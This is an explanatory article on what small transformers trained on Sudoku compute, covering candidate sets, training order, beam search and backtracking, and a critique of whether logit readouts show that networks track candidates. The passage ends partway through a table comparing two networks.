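# Candidate Sets and Search in Transformers Trained on Sudoku

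## What is a candidate set, and what was the model trained to do?

Sudoku is a number puzzle on a 9×9 grid. Since 2024, several research groups have used it to study transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, and in particular what they compute internally to reach an answer. Sudoku is useful for this because its rules are exact and an ordinary program can list which digits are still possible in each cell at any point in a game. Researchers can then compare that list with the network's internals.

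Much of this work builds on an experiment by Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024). In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, they trained a small transformer on Sudoku solutions, with the digits of each solution written in the order a solving program had found them. The network solved most of the test puzzles, and its scores for the digits in each cell largely agreed with the program's lists of the digits still possible there. Shah and colleagues took this as a sign of "a strong reasoning engine" inside the network. A more specific claim would be that the network keeps track of candidate sets and searches internally. How far that is true depends partly on how one defines "candidate set" and "search", since both terms can mean different things.

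### The rules and the two kinds of candidate set

A puzzle begins with some cells, the clues, already filled. The player fills the rest so that each row, column and 3×3 box contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A row, column or box is a *unit*, the term used in Norvig's *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (2006). The grid has 27 units, and each cell lies in three of them. A standard puzzle has only one solution.

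The *simple candidate set* of an empty cell contains the digits that do not yet appear in any of its three units. For the cell in row r and column c, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, define it as

cand(r, c) = {1, …, 9} \ (digits in the cell's row ∪ column ∪ box)

where the backslash means "without". Take an empty cell whose row already holds 1, 4 and 9 and whose column holds 3 and 6. Its box adds an 8. That rules out six digits, and the simple candidate set is {2, 5, 7}.

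Suppose the same row also runs through a neighbouring box, and every cell of that box where a 7 could still go lies in this row. The box needs a 7, so the row's 7 must be in that box and cannot be in our cell. This leaves {2, 5} as the candidates. The digits in the grid have not changed, so the formula above still gives {2, 5, 7}. The *solver's candidate set* is what remains after eliminations like this one. It can be smaller than the simple candidate set, and it depends on which eliminations the solver has made as well as on the digits in the grid.

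This difference affects what one can infer from a network's behaviour. A network can find the simple set just by checking which digits occur in the cell's row, column and box. To arrive at {2, 5}, it would also have to consider where a 7 can go in a box that doesn't contain the cell.

### The solver's seven strategies

The solver in the experiment uses seven strategies that human players also use:

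| Strategy | Pattern | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lone single (usually called a naked single) | A cell has one candidate left | Fills the cell |
| Hidden single | A digit has one possible cell left in a unit | Fills that cell |
| Naked pair | Two cells in a unit have the same two candidates | Removes both digits from the unit's other cells |
| Naked triplet | Three cells in a unit have the same three candidates | Removes all three digits from the unit's other cells |
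| Locked candidate | A digit's possible places in a box all lie in one row or column | Removes the digit from the rest of that row or column |
| XY-wing | A cell with two candidates is linked to two other two-candidate cells | Removes one digit from cells that share a unit with both of those others |
| Unique rectangle | Three corners of a rectangle have the same two candidates, and the fourth has at least one of them | Removes both digits from the fourth corner |

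Only the two kinds of single put a digit in the grid. The other five techniques only shorten the candidate lists, so the solver may have to apply several of them before a single appears. In our example, a locked candidate removed 7 from the cell's list, but the cell is still empty.

XY-wing is one of the harder techniques. It starts from a cell with exactly two candidates, called the pivot, such as our cell, which is now at {2, 5}. Suppose an empty cell further down the pivot's column has the candidates {2, 7}, and another cell in the pivot's box, in a different row and column, has {5, 7}. These two cells are the wings. If the pivot is 2, the first wing must be 7, and if the pivot is 5, the second wing must be 7. One of the wings is therefore 7, so the solver can remove 7 from the candidates of any cell that shares a unit with both. For example, an empty cell directly above or below the pivot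 in the same box shares a column with the first wing and a box with the second, so the solver can rule out 7 there without knowing the value of the pivot or either wing.

Unlike the other six strategies, which follow from the rules alone, the unique rectangle relies on the fact that people design puzzles to have only one solution. If all four corners of a rectangle spanning exactly two boxes were down to the same two digits, swapping those digits around the rectangle would give a second valid solution. So when three corners are down to those two digits, the fourth must hold a different one.

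### Constraint propagation and backtracking search

All seven strategies are forms of *constraint propagation*, which means using the rules to remove digits from candidate sets and filling cells when only one possibility is left, without guessing. Middlesex University's lecture notes *Constraint Propagation* class it as a type of inference that derives new values, or smaller sets of values, from old values and constraints.

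When propagation stalls, a solver can use *backtracking search*. It picks an empty cell, typically one with few candidates, guesses one of them, and follows the consequences. If they lead to a contradiction, such as an empty cell with no candidates left, the solver undoes the guess and everything that followed from it, then tries another digit. Norvig combined propagation with this kind of search, and the main idea took only about a page of code.

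Backtracking requires more memory than propagation. Propagation uses one board, whose candidate lists only get shorter. Backtracking also needs a hypothetical board and a way to recover the earlier one if the hypothesis fails. A network that backtracked internally would have to represent both boards, so saying that it backtracks is a much stronger claim than saying that it keeps a running list of candidates.

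XY-wing is close to search, since it considers both possible values of the pivot. But both values lead to the same conclusion, so the solver never enters a digit that it might later have to erase.

Shah and colleagues mostly use "search" in a third sense, to mean looking through the empty cells for one that is easy to fill next. Any solver that chooses its own order has to do this, including one that never guesses.

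### The puzzles

The puzzles come from a collection of 3 million that David Radcliffe posted in 2020 on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets. According to the copy of its description at OpenML (2022), the puzzles have 19 to 31 clues, and most have 23 to 26. Each puzzle therefore has 50 to 62 empty cells to fill.

Shah and colleagues adapted their solver from Dokusan, an open-source package. Its PyPI page, *Sudoku generator and solver with a step-by-step guidance*, lists the same seven techniques for its step-by-step solver and describes a separate backtracking solver. The researchers discarded every puzzle that the seven techniques could not solve, which left about 1.9 million. They set aside 0.1 million of these at random for testing and trained on the remaining 1.8 million.

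The filter removed more than a third of the collection. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025), a later paper on a different type of model, used the rejected puzzles as a hard test set and describes them as requiring a new strategy, backtracking or both. With those puzzles removed, no puzzle in the original experiment's training or test set requires a guess, so a high test score cannot by itself show that the network can backtrack.

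Shah and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for the filter. Sudoku generalised to an n×n grid is NP-complete, so no known method solves every puzzle in a manageable (polynomial in n) running time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Each of the seven strategies runs in polynomial time, so keeping only the puzzles they can solve guaranteed that an efficient procedure could do the network's task.

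The collection also includes a difficulty rating for each puzzle, which can be misleading. The rating is the average depth of the search tree an automated solver needed over ten attempts, and it goes up to 8.5. Many puzzles rated above zero still passed the filter, because the rating program uses only some simple eliminations and guesses when those run out. The seven-strategy solver may get further at those points with a strategy such as an XY-wing.

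### The training text

A transformer works on sequences of symbols called tokens. Shah and colleagues wrote each cell as three of them: row, column, value. The tokens 4, 7, 2 mean that the cell in row 4 and column 7 holds a 2. The clues come first and the remaining cells follow in *solver order*, the puzzle-specific order in which the solver filled them. The solver tries its easier strategies before its harder ones, so the easiest cells tend to come early. (Training on this order, as opposed to a fixed or random one, made a very large difference to accuracy.)

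A full grid is 81 triplets, or 243 tokens. With 25 clues, the first 75 tokens state the problem and the other 168 give the solution. The training code from Google Research (2024) sets the sequence length to 243 and the vocabulary size to 11. The nine digits therefore serve as row numbers, column numbers and values, and the network has to distinguish these by their position in the sequence. No token identifies the box, so the network has to learn from the examples which cells share one.

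The network was trained on *next-token prediction*. At each point in the sequence, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the correct token gets probability p, the loss at that point is −log p, which is near zero when p is near 1 and grows as p falls. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss. Shah and colleagues did not apply the loss to the clues, which is sensible because nothing earlier in the text determines them. In the solution, the loss covers all three tokens of each triplet, so the network learns both which cell to fill next and which digit to put there.

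The eliminations never appear in this text. Suppose our cell, down to {2, 5}, loses its 5 when the solver places a 5 in another cell of its column. The cell is now a naked single, and the solver fills it. The sequence records only the cell's row, its column and the digit 2. It omits the earlier elimination of the 7 using the neighbouring box, although without that step the cell would still have had two candidates, 2 and 7.

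The researchers did have this information. In the data files, which Kulin Shah published on GitHub (account kulinshah98), each cell has a fourth entry giving the strategy or strategies behind its value. But the 243 tokens are just enough for the 81 triplets, with no room for strategy codes or candidate lists. There is also no symbol for retracting a digit, so every triplet the network produces stays in the sequence, right or wrong, and later predictions build on it.

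In solver order, the model predicts a cell only after the solver has determined its value. If the cell is a hidden single, its candidate set may still contain several digits at that point, but the loss rewards only the correct one. No part of the loss directly trains the model to list the possible digits.

### The network and how researchers look inside it

The network follows the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Shah and colleagues trained their network from scratch on Sudoku alone. It has 42 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Training ran for 4 million steps with 64 puzzles per step, or roughly 140 passes through the training set.

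The network holds a vector, here a list of 576 numbers, for each token in the sequence. Eight *layers* run in order, each adding its output to these vectors, and the running total at each position is the *residual stream*. Within a layer, eight *attention heads* bring in information from the current and earlier positions, each with its own learned pattern of which positions to draw on. A small feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each position separately.

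After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. When the last two tokens are a row and a column, the logits include a score for placing each digit in that cell. Shah and colleagues compared these digit scores with the solver's candidate sets.

This design limits how much the network can compute before it predicts each token, because information passes through only eight layers. Later positions can reuse what the network computed at earlier ones, but unlike a conventional solver, the network has no loop that runs until it finds the answer.

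Logits show only the end of the computation. To examine the middle, researchers use *linear probes*, simple classifiers that they train to read a stated fact from the network's internal activations. Kniazev and Fijalkow, who studied a Sudoku transformer with the same number of layers and heads and the same width, used probes of the form

P(fact is true) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the residual-stream vector at some position and layer, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The fact might be "7 is a candidate in this cell". If the probe gives the right answer on puzzles it wasn't trained on, a weighted sum can extract the information from the vector. The network may not use that information, however. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. One method is *activation patching*, which replaces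 some of the activations, often with values from a run on another board.

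## How well does the model solve puzzles, and what kind of search does that take?

Shah and colleagues scored their network in two ways. *Cell accuracy* is the share of empty cells that the network fills correctly, and *puzzle accuracy* is the share of puzzles in which it fills every cell correctly. The order in which the network fills the cells does not affect either score. However, depending on the order of the cells in the training text, the network learned to solve either most puzzles or almost none.

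### Three training orders

The researchers trained the same design on the same puzzles, written out in three different orders:

| Order of the cells in the training text | Cell accuracy | Puzzle accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Fixed (row by row from the top left) | 58.64% | 7.2% |
| Solver order | 94.23% | 87.18% |

In the fixed order, the network must start with the first empty cell of the top row. The solver might fill it only after forty others, but the network must predict that cell's digit right after the clues, with only eight layers of computation. In solver order, the network can fill in the easy digits first and use them to work out the harder ones.

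In terms of pure probability, the order shouldn't matter. A puzzle has one solution, so the clues already settle every digit, and the digits filled in along the way add no information. Ma, Zhong and Wang (2025), in *Reinforced Context Order Recovery for Adaptive Reasoning and Planning*, account for the difference with a measure of uncertainty that allows for limited computing ability:

H_V(B | A) = the minimum, over all predictors f in V, of the average of −log f(b | a)

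Here V is a set of predictors, such as all networks of a certain design, and f(b | a) is the probability that predictor f gives to outcome b after seeing a. H_V is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set can reach. With unlimited computing power, H_V is zero for every cell from the start. For an eight-layer network, it can be high for a cell at first, then drop once the board holds a few more digits.

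The solver-order scores imply that errors are concentrated in a minority of puzzles. If each puzzle had 55 empty cells and errors occurred independently, a cell accuracy of 94.23% would leave only about 4% of puzzles fully correct. The actual figure is 87.18%, and in the remaining puzzles nearly half of the cells are wrong on average. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that the first mistake in a puzzle tends to come early, while many cells are still empty, and that most of the other mistakes come later, since the network cannot erase a wrong digit.

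### Choosing a cell and finding its digit

Each step of a solution involves choosing a cell and working out its digit. To find out which of the two caused the errors, Shah and colleagues had the solver choose the cell it would fill next on the current board at each step, so the network only had to supply the digit. Cell accuracy rose from 94.23% to 99.02%.

The share of wrong cells fell from 5.77% to 0.98%, so about five in six errors resulted from a poor choice of which cell to fill. The network may have made fewer poor choices than errors, since one premature digit early on can make dozens of later cells wrong.

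The same hints raised the cell accuracy of the network trained in random order by only about 3 points, to 54.57%. Shah and colleagues suspect that this network had to predict so many hard cells during training that it failed to learn even the easy deductions properly.

The 99.02% figure covers only the cell that the solver finds easiest at each step. On some boards even that cell takes several eliminations, but the network never has to fill a cell that the solver would leave for later, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well it handles those cells.

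Choosing a cell is also hard to separate from deducing its digit. To see that a cell is a naked single, a solver has to work out its candidates, which also gives the digit. A network that picks cells well has probably done much of the deduction before it writes the row number.

In the failures that Shah and colleagues illustrate, the network put a wrong digit in one cell while another cell was easy to fill. It missed cells that were easy because of their box more often than those that were easy because of their row or column. The researchers suggest this may be because the tokens don't include a cell's box. They propose adding a box number to the input but leave that for future work.

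### Beam search

The network normally writes the token it rates most likely, which is called greedy decoding. The hint experiment suggested that the network sometimes rated several cells about equally likely and might do better by pursuing more than one. Shah and colleagues therefore tried *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions (the width) instead of one. At each step, the search extends each partial solution by one token, multiplies the probabilities of all its tokens so far, and keeps the solutions with the highest products.

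Suppose the network gives row 2 a probability of 0.40 for the next cell and row 7 a probability of 0.35, and that in either row it gives one column a probability close to 1. Greedy decoding picks row 2. If the most likely digit for that cell has a probability of 0.50, the whole move has a probability of about 0.20. If the most likely digit for the cell in row 7 has a probability of 0.99, that move has a probability of about 0.35. Beam search would keep both moves and rank the one in row 7 higher.

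Beam search with a width of 3 raised puzzle accuracy from 87.18% to 91.36%, and a width of 5 raised it to 94.21%, the figure reported in the paper's abstract. This is easy to confuse with 94.23%, the cell accuracy without beam search. Cell accuracy at width 5 was 98.03%. The gains were larger on puzzles with higher difficulty ratings, but the network still solved only around half of the puzzles rated between 3 and 3.5.

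Shah and colleagues also compared their network with the earlier recurrent relational network, which has the structure of Sudoku built in. On the 18,000 puzzles used to test the earlier network, theirs solved 95.43% with a width of 5, while the recurrent relational network solved 96.6%.

### Is solver order necessary?

Shah and colleagues concluded that transformers fail to learn Sudoku unless they are trained in solver order. Solver order made less difference in their second experiment, which used Zebra puzzles, where a list of clues about, say, house colours and favourite drinks determines who lives where and likes what. A network trained in solver order solved 91.17% of these, or 92.04% with beam search. Training in a random order produced almost no correct solutions, but a network trained in a fixed order solved 79.36%. The researchers attribute the fixed-order result to the many small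 puzzles in the set, which are easier to solve.

*Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, by Jaeyeon Kim, Kulin Shah and colleagues, poses a stronger challenge. They used the same Sudoku data to train a *masked diffusion model*, a network that learns to predict randomly hidden tokens from the remaining ones. It receives no information about the solver's order. When it solves a puzzle, it gives probabilities for all the empty cells at once, and a separate rule decides which cell to fill next.

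This model has 6 million parameters, compared with 42 million for the original network. It solved 6.88% of the puzzles when it filled cells in random order, and 18.51% when it always filled the cell with the single most probable digit. The best rule was to fill the cell with the largest gap in probability between its two most likely digits. With that rule, the model solved 89.49% of the puzzles, slightly more than the solver-order network solves without beam search.

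The last two rules can pick different cells when no cell on the board is certain. For example, the model might give 0.50 to a 2 and 0.48 to a 5 in one cell, and 0.45 to a 7 and at most 0.10 to any other digit in another. The top-probability rule picks the first cell, even though the 2 and the 5 have almost equal probability. The gap rule picks the second, because the gap between its top two digits is at least 0.35, compared with 0.02 in the first.

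If the model's probabilities were accurate, however, the first cell would be slightly safer for that one step. The gap rule's large advantage may therefore depend on the particular errors in this model's probabilities. *Scheduling Thoughts* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both rules on a different Sudoku dataset, using a diffusion model with about a billion parameters. The top-probability rule did slightly better there, scoring 82.0% against the gap rule's 80.0%.

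A network can solve most of these puzzles without having seen the solver's order. So the claim that this order is necessary can hold only for left-to-right models, which learn to write the cells in the order of their training text.

Not every model that writes one token after another needs to be trained on a solver's order to solve puzzles well. Ma and colleagues added a component to the GPT-2 design that scores every empty cell and picks the next one to fill. During training, this component was rewarded when the digit predictor gave the correct digit a probability above a set threshold, so it learned to favour cells that the predictor could already solve. Without any order labels, the system solved 90.17% of Shah and colleagues' Sudoku puzzles and 99.05% of their Zebra puzzles, compared with 87.18% and 91.17% for solver-order training.

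The solver's order is not always the best one to follow. When Xu and colleagues made their diffusion model fill cells in an expert order based on Shah and colleagues' work, it solved 76.6% of puzzles, fewer than with the top-probability rule. It solved 91.8% with an order learned from its own predictions. After they trained the model further on each of these two orders, it solved 97.8% with the expert order and 97.5% with the learned one. A good order seems to be one that puts easy cells first and that the network has practised, and the solver's order is one of several that meet both conditions.

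### Trying alternatives

So far "search" has meant choosing which cell to fill next, not backtracking, which the filtered puzzles never require. Shah and colleagues call this a limitation, noting that in their setting progress on any cell counts as progress on the puzzle.

Beam search explores alternatives, but a program outside the network manages them. The program stores the partial solutions and discards the less probable ones, while the network extends each one without access to the others. Beam search also differs from backtracking because it never checks for contradictions and cannot return to a partial solution it has dropped.

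Kim and colleagues tested both kinds of network on the harder puzzles that the original filter had removed. The solver-order network solved 32.57% of them, and the diffusion model using the gap rule solved 49.88%.

Networks that cannot take back a digit still solve some of these puzzles. They may have learned some eliminations that the solver lacks, or they may write the most likely digit when they get stuck and sometimes be right. They may need only one correct guess, since Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, found that about 99.8% of randomly generated puzzles can be finished with naked and hidden singles once a single well-chosen digit is filled in. A score of 32.57% or 49.88% is therefore not proof of backtracking.

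Giannoulis and colleagues taught a transformer to backtrack by including the whole process in its training text. They used the same 42-million-parameter design as Shah and colleagues, but with one token per move instead of three. In their transcripts, the model first fills every cell it can with naked and hidden singles. If cells remain, it writes a token to mark the end of this phase, a number for the current level of guessing, and a guess. It then goes back to filling singles. If it reaches a contradiction, it writes a "dead end" token and tries another digit in the cell where it last guessed. The answer for each cell is the last digit written for it.

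This model solved 98.9% of puzzles from the unfiltered collection:

| Model | Filtered puzzles | Puzzles the filter removed | Unfiltered collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver-order transformer | 87.18% | 32.57% | 67.16% (apparently derived) |
| Diffusion model with the gap rule | 89.49% | 49.88% | 74.97% (apparently derived) |
| Transformer trained on guesses and backtracking | 99.5% | not reported | 98.9% |

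The two derived figures come from Giannoulis and colleagues' comparison table, but they don't appear to be new test runs. They match averages weighted by the 1.9 million puzzles that the filter kept and the 1.1 million that it removed:

(1.9 × 87.18 + 1.1 × 32.57) / 3 = 67.16

The same calculation with the diffusion model's two scores gives 74.97. If the figures come from these averages, they are reasonable estimates but add no evidence beyond what Kim and colleagues had already published. The models being compared were also trained on different data, the backtracking model on random puzzles of all kinds and the other two only on filtered ones.

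The model's 99.5% on the filtered puzzles is perhaps more surprising. Its transcripts contain none of the five elimination strategies, so it has to guess where Shah and colleagues' solver would use an XY-wing. Trial and error apparently substitutes for the harder deductions.

Here the network does the backtracking itself and writes it out in the sequence. The abandoned digits and dead-end tokens stay there, where the network can refer back to them, so it doesn't need to hold a second board in its activations. A network trained on Shah and colleagues' format would have to do all of its backtracking internally.

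Later models have also reached high scores on puzzles from this collection. Kniazev and Fijalkow report 97.5% puzzle accuracy on 150,000 held-out puzzles. In *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026), a transformer trained on a harder dataset solved all but one of the unfiltered puzzles in its test. Kathuria and Kumar (2026), in *Leveraging Pretrained Language Models as Energy Functions for Glauber Dynamics Text Diffusion*, correct mistakes in another way. Their model writes a complete draft, then revises it several times, choosing each token again based on all the others. They report that it beats masked diffusion models on the same Sudoku and Zebra tasks, without any special training on order.

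### Search on larger problems

A Sudoku grid always has 81 cells, so these scores cannot show whether the methods would work on larger problems. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, studied this with a simpler task. They gave small transformers a list of one-way connections between points, a start and a goal, and asked for the next point on a path to the goal. They could make the task harder by adding points or by requiring the model to look more steps ahead.

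With suitable training data, the transformers learned the task almost perfectly on small graphs. Randomly generated graphs rarely require looking more than a step or two ahead, and a model trained on them did poorly when the goal was further away. Training on an even mix of distances produced a model that did well at all of them.

Saparov and colleagues then traced the computation inside the successful models. For each point, the network stores the set of points reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so if 3 is reachable from 1, and 5 from 3, the next layer can record that 5 is reachable from 1. The distance the sets cover can double with each layer. The search takes place entirely inside the network and involves no guessing or undoing, because the network follows all the paths in parallel.

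However, the models had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew. With eight layers and graphs of up to about 50 points, hardly any training runs succeeded. Larger networks didn't help either. On graphs of up to 31 points, models with 0.9 to 60 million parameters showed no clear relation between size and the amount of training needed to master the task.

Writing out the search helped only partly. When Saparov and colleagues trained models to continue a written depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck and then backs up, three layers were enough to learn the task at every graph size they tried. But the models still struggled more as the graphs grew, and extra parameters again made no difference. This calls for caution about the 98.9% that Giannoulis and colleagues achieved with written backtracking. They also reached 99% on the logic problem 1-in-3 SAT, so the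 method isn't limited to Sudoku, but they acknowledge that depth-first search itself quickly becomes impractical as problems grow.

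## Does the model keep track of the candidate sets?

Shah and colleagues concluded that their solver-order network implicitly keeps track of a candidate set for each empty cell, and that these sets match the solver's. Their evidence is a single measurement taken from the network's output scores.

### Reading candidates from the logits

The measurement starts with a partly filled board s from a test puzzle and an empty cell in row r and column c. The solver supplies its candidate set for that cell, written f\*(s, r, c), which contains k digits. The researchers then give the network the tokens for the board, followed by r and c. The next token should be a digit, so the logits now rank the nine digits for that cell. The k highest-scoring digits count as the network's candidate set, m(s, r, c), and the cell's score is

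|f\*(s, r, c) ∩ m(s, r, c)| / k

This is the share of the solver's candidates that also appear in the network's set.

For the cell from earlier, the solver's candidate set is {2, 5}, so k is 2. If the network's top two digits are 2 and 5, in either order, the score is 1. If they are 2 and 7, the score is 1/2.

Left to itself, the network would choose its own next cell. Supplying the row and column forces it to give scores for a cell it might not have chosen, and Shah and colleagues did this for every empty cell on the board. They repeated the measurement at nine stages of the solution and averaged the scores over the puzzles that the network solved correctly:

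| Filled cells | Empty cells | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 46 | 93.19% |
| 40 | 41 | 93.23% |
| 45 | 36 | 94.14% |
| 50 | 31 | 94.81% |
| 55 | 26 | 94.70% |
| 60 | 21 | 96.60% |
| 65 | 16 | 97.71% |
| 70 | 11 | 98.54% |
| 75 | 6 | 99.37% |

These figures are average overlaps, so the share of sets that match exactly could be lower. If every set had two digits, for example, one wrong digit would reduce a set's overlap to 50%, and an average overlap of 93.19% could mean that about 14% of the sets had one digit wrong.

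### Was this linear probing?

The paper's abstract attributes the candidate-set result to "linear probing", as does Shah and colleagues' abstract for the NeurIPS conference. The term normally means training a classifier on a network's internal activations, but Shah and colleagues did not train one. In the section that describes the method, they write, "we are just reading the logits and not even training a linear function". They acknowledge that this differs from the usual kind of probing and explain that they use the word in a more general sense.

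Another version of the abstract, in Shah and Dikkala (2024), *Causal language modeling can elicit search and reasoning capabilities on synthetic tasks*, states that linear probing recovers "high-level strategy information". This phrase suggests facts such as which solving technique applies, but the full paper reports no test for such facts, only the comparison of candidate sets.

The readout is linear in a loose sense, because the network's last step multiplies its final vector by a matrix to get the logits. But the matrix's values come from training the network to predict the next token, not from fitting them to the solver's candidate sets.

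A trained probe can learn part of a task itself, so researchers have to check how much of its success comes from the network and how much from the probe. A logit readout avoids this problem, but it doesn't show where in the network the candidate information arises, or in what form.

### What would a weaker predictor score?

An overlap of 93% sounds high, but its meaning depends on what a predictor with less knowledge would score. Shah and colleagues report no such baseline. The following figures are calculations from their formula, not results from their paper. They use the same cell, with the solver's set {2, 5}, the simple candidate set {2, 5, 7} and the correct digit 2:

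| How a predictor picks its two digits | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random from all nine digits | 2/9 (22%) |
| The correct digit, plus one at random from the other eight | 9/16 (56%) |
| At random from the simple candidate set | 2/3 (67%) |
| The correct digit, plus one at random from the rest of the simple set | 3/4 (75%) |

A predictor that uses only the simple set therefore scores two thirds on this cell without eliminating the 7. In general, if the simple set has n digits and the solver's set has k of them, picking k digits at random from the simple set scores k/n on average. If the solver has made only the simple eliminations, k equals n and the score is 1.

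The average over a whole board therefore depends on how often the two kinds of set differ, which the paper does not report. Suppose that the solver has cut three candidates to two in a fifth of the empty cells and that the sets are identical in the rest. A predictor that knew only the simple sets would then score

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.933

or 93.3%, almost exactly the network's result at 35 filled cells. The one-fifth is invented, and if the sets differ much more often than that, the network's score is more impressive. Without the real figure, the overlap is good evidence that the network can work out which digits the row, column and box rule out, but it cannot isolate knowledge of the harder eliminations.

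The solver makes this problem worse by trying easier strategies first. On a board where singles have been enough so far, it may not have made any of the harder eliminations, in which case its candidate sets are just the simple ones.

The score could even penalise a network for ruling out a candidate earlier than the solver does. Until the solver uses the locked candidate to remove the 7, its set for our cell is {2, 5, 7} and k is 3. A network that had already ruled out the 7 would not necessarily rank it above a 1 or a 4, which are also impossible. If the network's top three digits were 2, 5 and 1, it would score only 2/3.

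### Set sizes and the choice of puzzles

The method has some further limits that Shah and colleagues don't discuss.

One weakness of this test is that the readout gets the number of digits to take, k, from the solver. Suppose the network gives probabilities of 0.97 to the 2, 0.015 to the 5 and 0.014 to the 7. With k set to 2, the readout returns {2, 5} and is scored as fully correct, although the network barely distinguishes the 5, which the solver still allows, from the 7, which the solver has ruled out. Someone who saw only the network's probabilities could not tell whether the set should contain one, two or three digits. A stricter test would also take the size of the set from the network, perhaps by counting every digit above a fixed probability.

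The average also leaves out the puzzles that the network failed to solve, about 13% of the test set without beam search. It makes sense to exclude boards that contain a wrong digit, since candidate sets mean little once the puzzle has no valid solution. But the boards before the first mistake are still valid, and measuring the overlap on them could help explain the failures. A lower overlap than on solved puzzles would suggest that bad candidate information contributes to the mistakes, while a similar overlap would make another cause more likely.

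The rise towards 99.37% is also less informative than it looks. A row with two empty cells is missing only two digits, so each of those cells has at most two candidates, and the same limit applies to columns and boxes. With six empty cells left on the whole board, most candidate sets must be very small, and many will contain one digit. For those, the readout takes only the network's top digit, and the score is 1 if that digit is correct and 0 if it isn't, which is the same as ordinary cell accuracy.

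The early figures are therefore more informative about candidate sets than the late ones, but they don't cover the start of a puzzle. The puzzles have 19 to 31 clues, so by the time 35 cells are full, the solver has placed at least four digits, and often more than ten.

### Producing a set and keeping track of it

Keeping track of candidates usually means having the lists available while solving and updating them as the board changes. The readout tests only whether the network can rank the digits for one cell after receiving that cell's row and column. The network could compute that ranking on the spot from the digits already in the text, without having stored anything about the cell beforehand. With 35 cells filled, getting all the candidate sets takes 46 separate queries, and a network could score well on every one without ever representing more than a few sets at once.

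The readout is applied after the network has chosen its next cell by predicting the row and column, so it doesn't show whether candidate sets guide the search. To show that, Shah and colleagues would have had to find the sets in the activations at the point where the network makes this choice, then change them and see whether it chooses a different cell, but they did neither.

Their experiment with hints traced most of the errors to the choice of cell, which gives some reason to doubt that the model keeps track of the candidate sets. The network could be good at working out one cell's candidates when asked but have less complete information about the board when choosing where to go next. It could also have all the sets and use them badly. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases.

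*Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* showed with its gap rule that digit scores can at least contain the information needed to choose a cell. But an outside program applied that rule by comparing the probabilities for all the empty cells. A left-to-right network would have to make that comparison internally.

### Could the candidate sets just be uncertainty?

There is a simpler way to explain the overlap. A predictor that is unsure of a digit should spread its probability over the digits that could be right, and in Sudoku those are the candidates. The training loss rewards this. Suppose that, among all the training cases that a network cannot tell apart, digit d is correct in a share q(d) of them. If the network gives d the probability p(d), its average loss on those cases is

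−Σ q(d) log p(d)

where the sum runs over the nine digits. The loss is lowest when p(d) equals q(d) for every digit. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* states the corresponding result for diffusion models, whose ideal prediction for a hidden token is its probability given the visible ones.

In our cell, the shares might be 50% for the 2, 35% for the 5 and 15% for the 7. The other six digits already appear in the cell's row, column or box, so their shares are zero. A network that learned these probabilities would rank 2 and 5 highest and match the solver's set perfectly, even if it still gave the 7 a 15% probability and kept no list of candidates for any other purpose.

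Under this explanation, the network has still learned something about the rules. To give almost no probability to the six excluded digits, it has to take account of all three units, which amounts to working out the simple candidate set. But it doesn't need to maintain a separate list of candidates and reason with it.

Shah and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but they do note that the match extends to all empty cells, including those that are hard to fill, and that training never directly rewards the network for producing candidate sets.

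The solver order makes these points stronger. A network trained in random order constantly has to predict digits that it cannot yet work out, so its training pushes it to learn how to spread its probability. The solver-order network has to predict a digit only when the solver has just determined it. In principle it could put nearly all the probability on one digit every time, and it is never trained to rank the digits for a cell that is still open. If it ranks them sensibly, then what it learned carries over to a kind of prediction that was not part of its training.

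However, the carry-over may not require much. To fill a naked single, a network can lower the scores of the eight digits that already appear in the cell's units, which leaves the remaining digit with the highest score. If it does the same to our cell while that cell is still open, it lowers the scores of 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9, so 2, 5 and 7 score highest. The simple candidate set therefore appears with no extra learning. Ruling out the 7 does take extra learning, but the overlap doesn't isolate that step.

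Training also indirectly rewards working out candidates across the whole grid, because the network has to predict which cell the solver fills next. For a naked single, that means detecting that only one candidate is left. This makes it more plausible that the network has some candidate information before it is asked about a particular cell. But predicting the next cell doesn't require full candidate lists, since a network could learn to detect cells that are ready to fill without recording which digits remain possible in the others.

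### A more direct test

No later study seems to have repeated the measurement on this network. Giannoulis and colleagues used the same design but compared how many puzzles the models solved. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained probes, but on a different network and only for simple candidate sets.

A replication could separate the explanations by testing only cells where the solver's set is smaller than the simple one. In our cell, it would check whether the 7 scores lower than both the 2 and the 5. A network that tracked only the simple set would rank the 7 last about a third of the time. Comparing the 7 with the 5 alone would be better, because the 2 may score highly just for being the right answer. The 5 and the 7 are both wrong, but the solver has eliminated only the 7. A network that didn't track this elimination should do no better than chance at ranking the 7 lower, unless other features of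 the board favour one of the two digits.

The data Shah and colleagues released would help find suitable boards, since it records which strategies the solver needed for each cell. The same test on the random-order network would be a useful comparison, because uncertainty alone should produce candidate-like rankings there. The paper reports the accuracy of this network but not its overlap with the solver's candidate sets.

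## What have later studies found inside Sudoku-solving networks?

The logit readout gives the candidates for one cell, after the network has received that cell's row and column. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that a network's activations already contained the candidates for the whole board after it had read the clues but before it had filled a cell, though only as simple candidate sets.

### A similar network, trained differently

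This network has almost the same design as the original one, but the experiment was not a replication:

| | Shah and colleagues | Kniazev and Fijalkow |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, heads, width | 8, 8, 576 | 8, 8, 576 |
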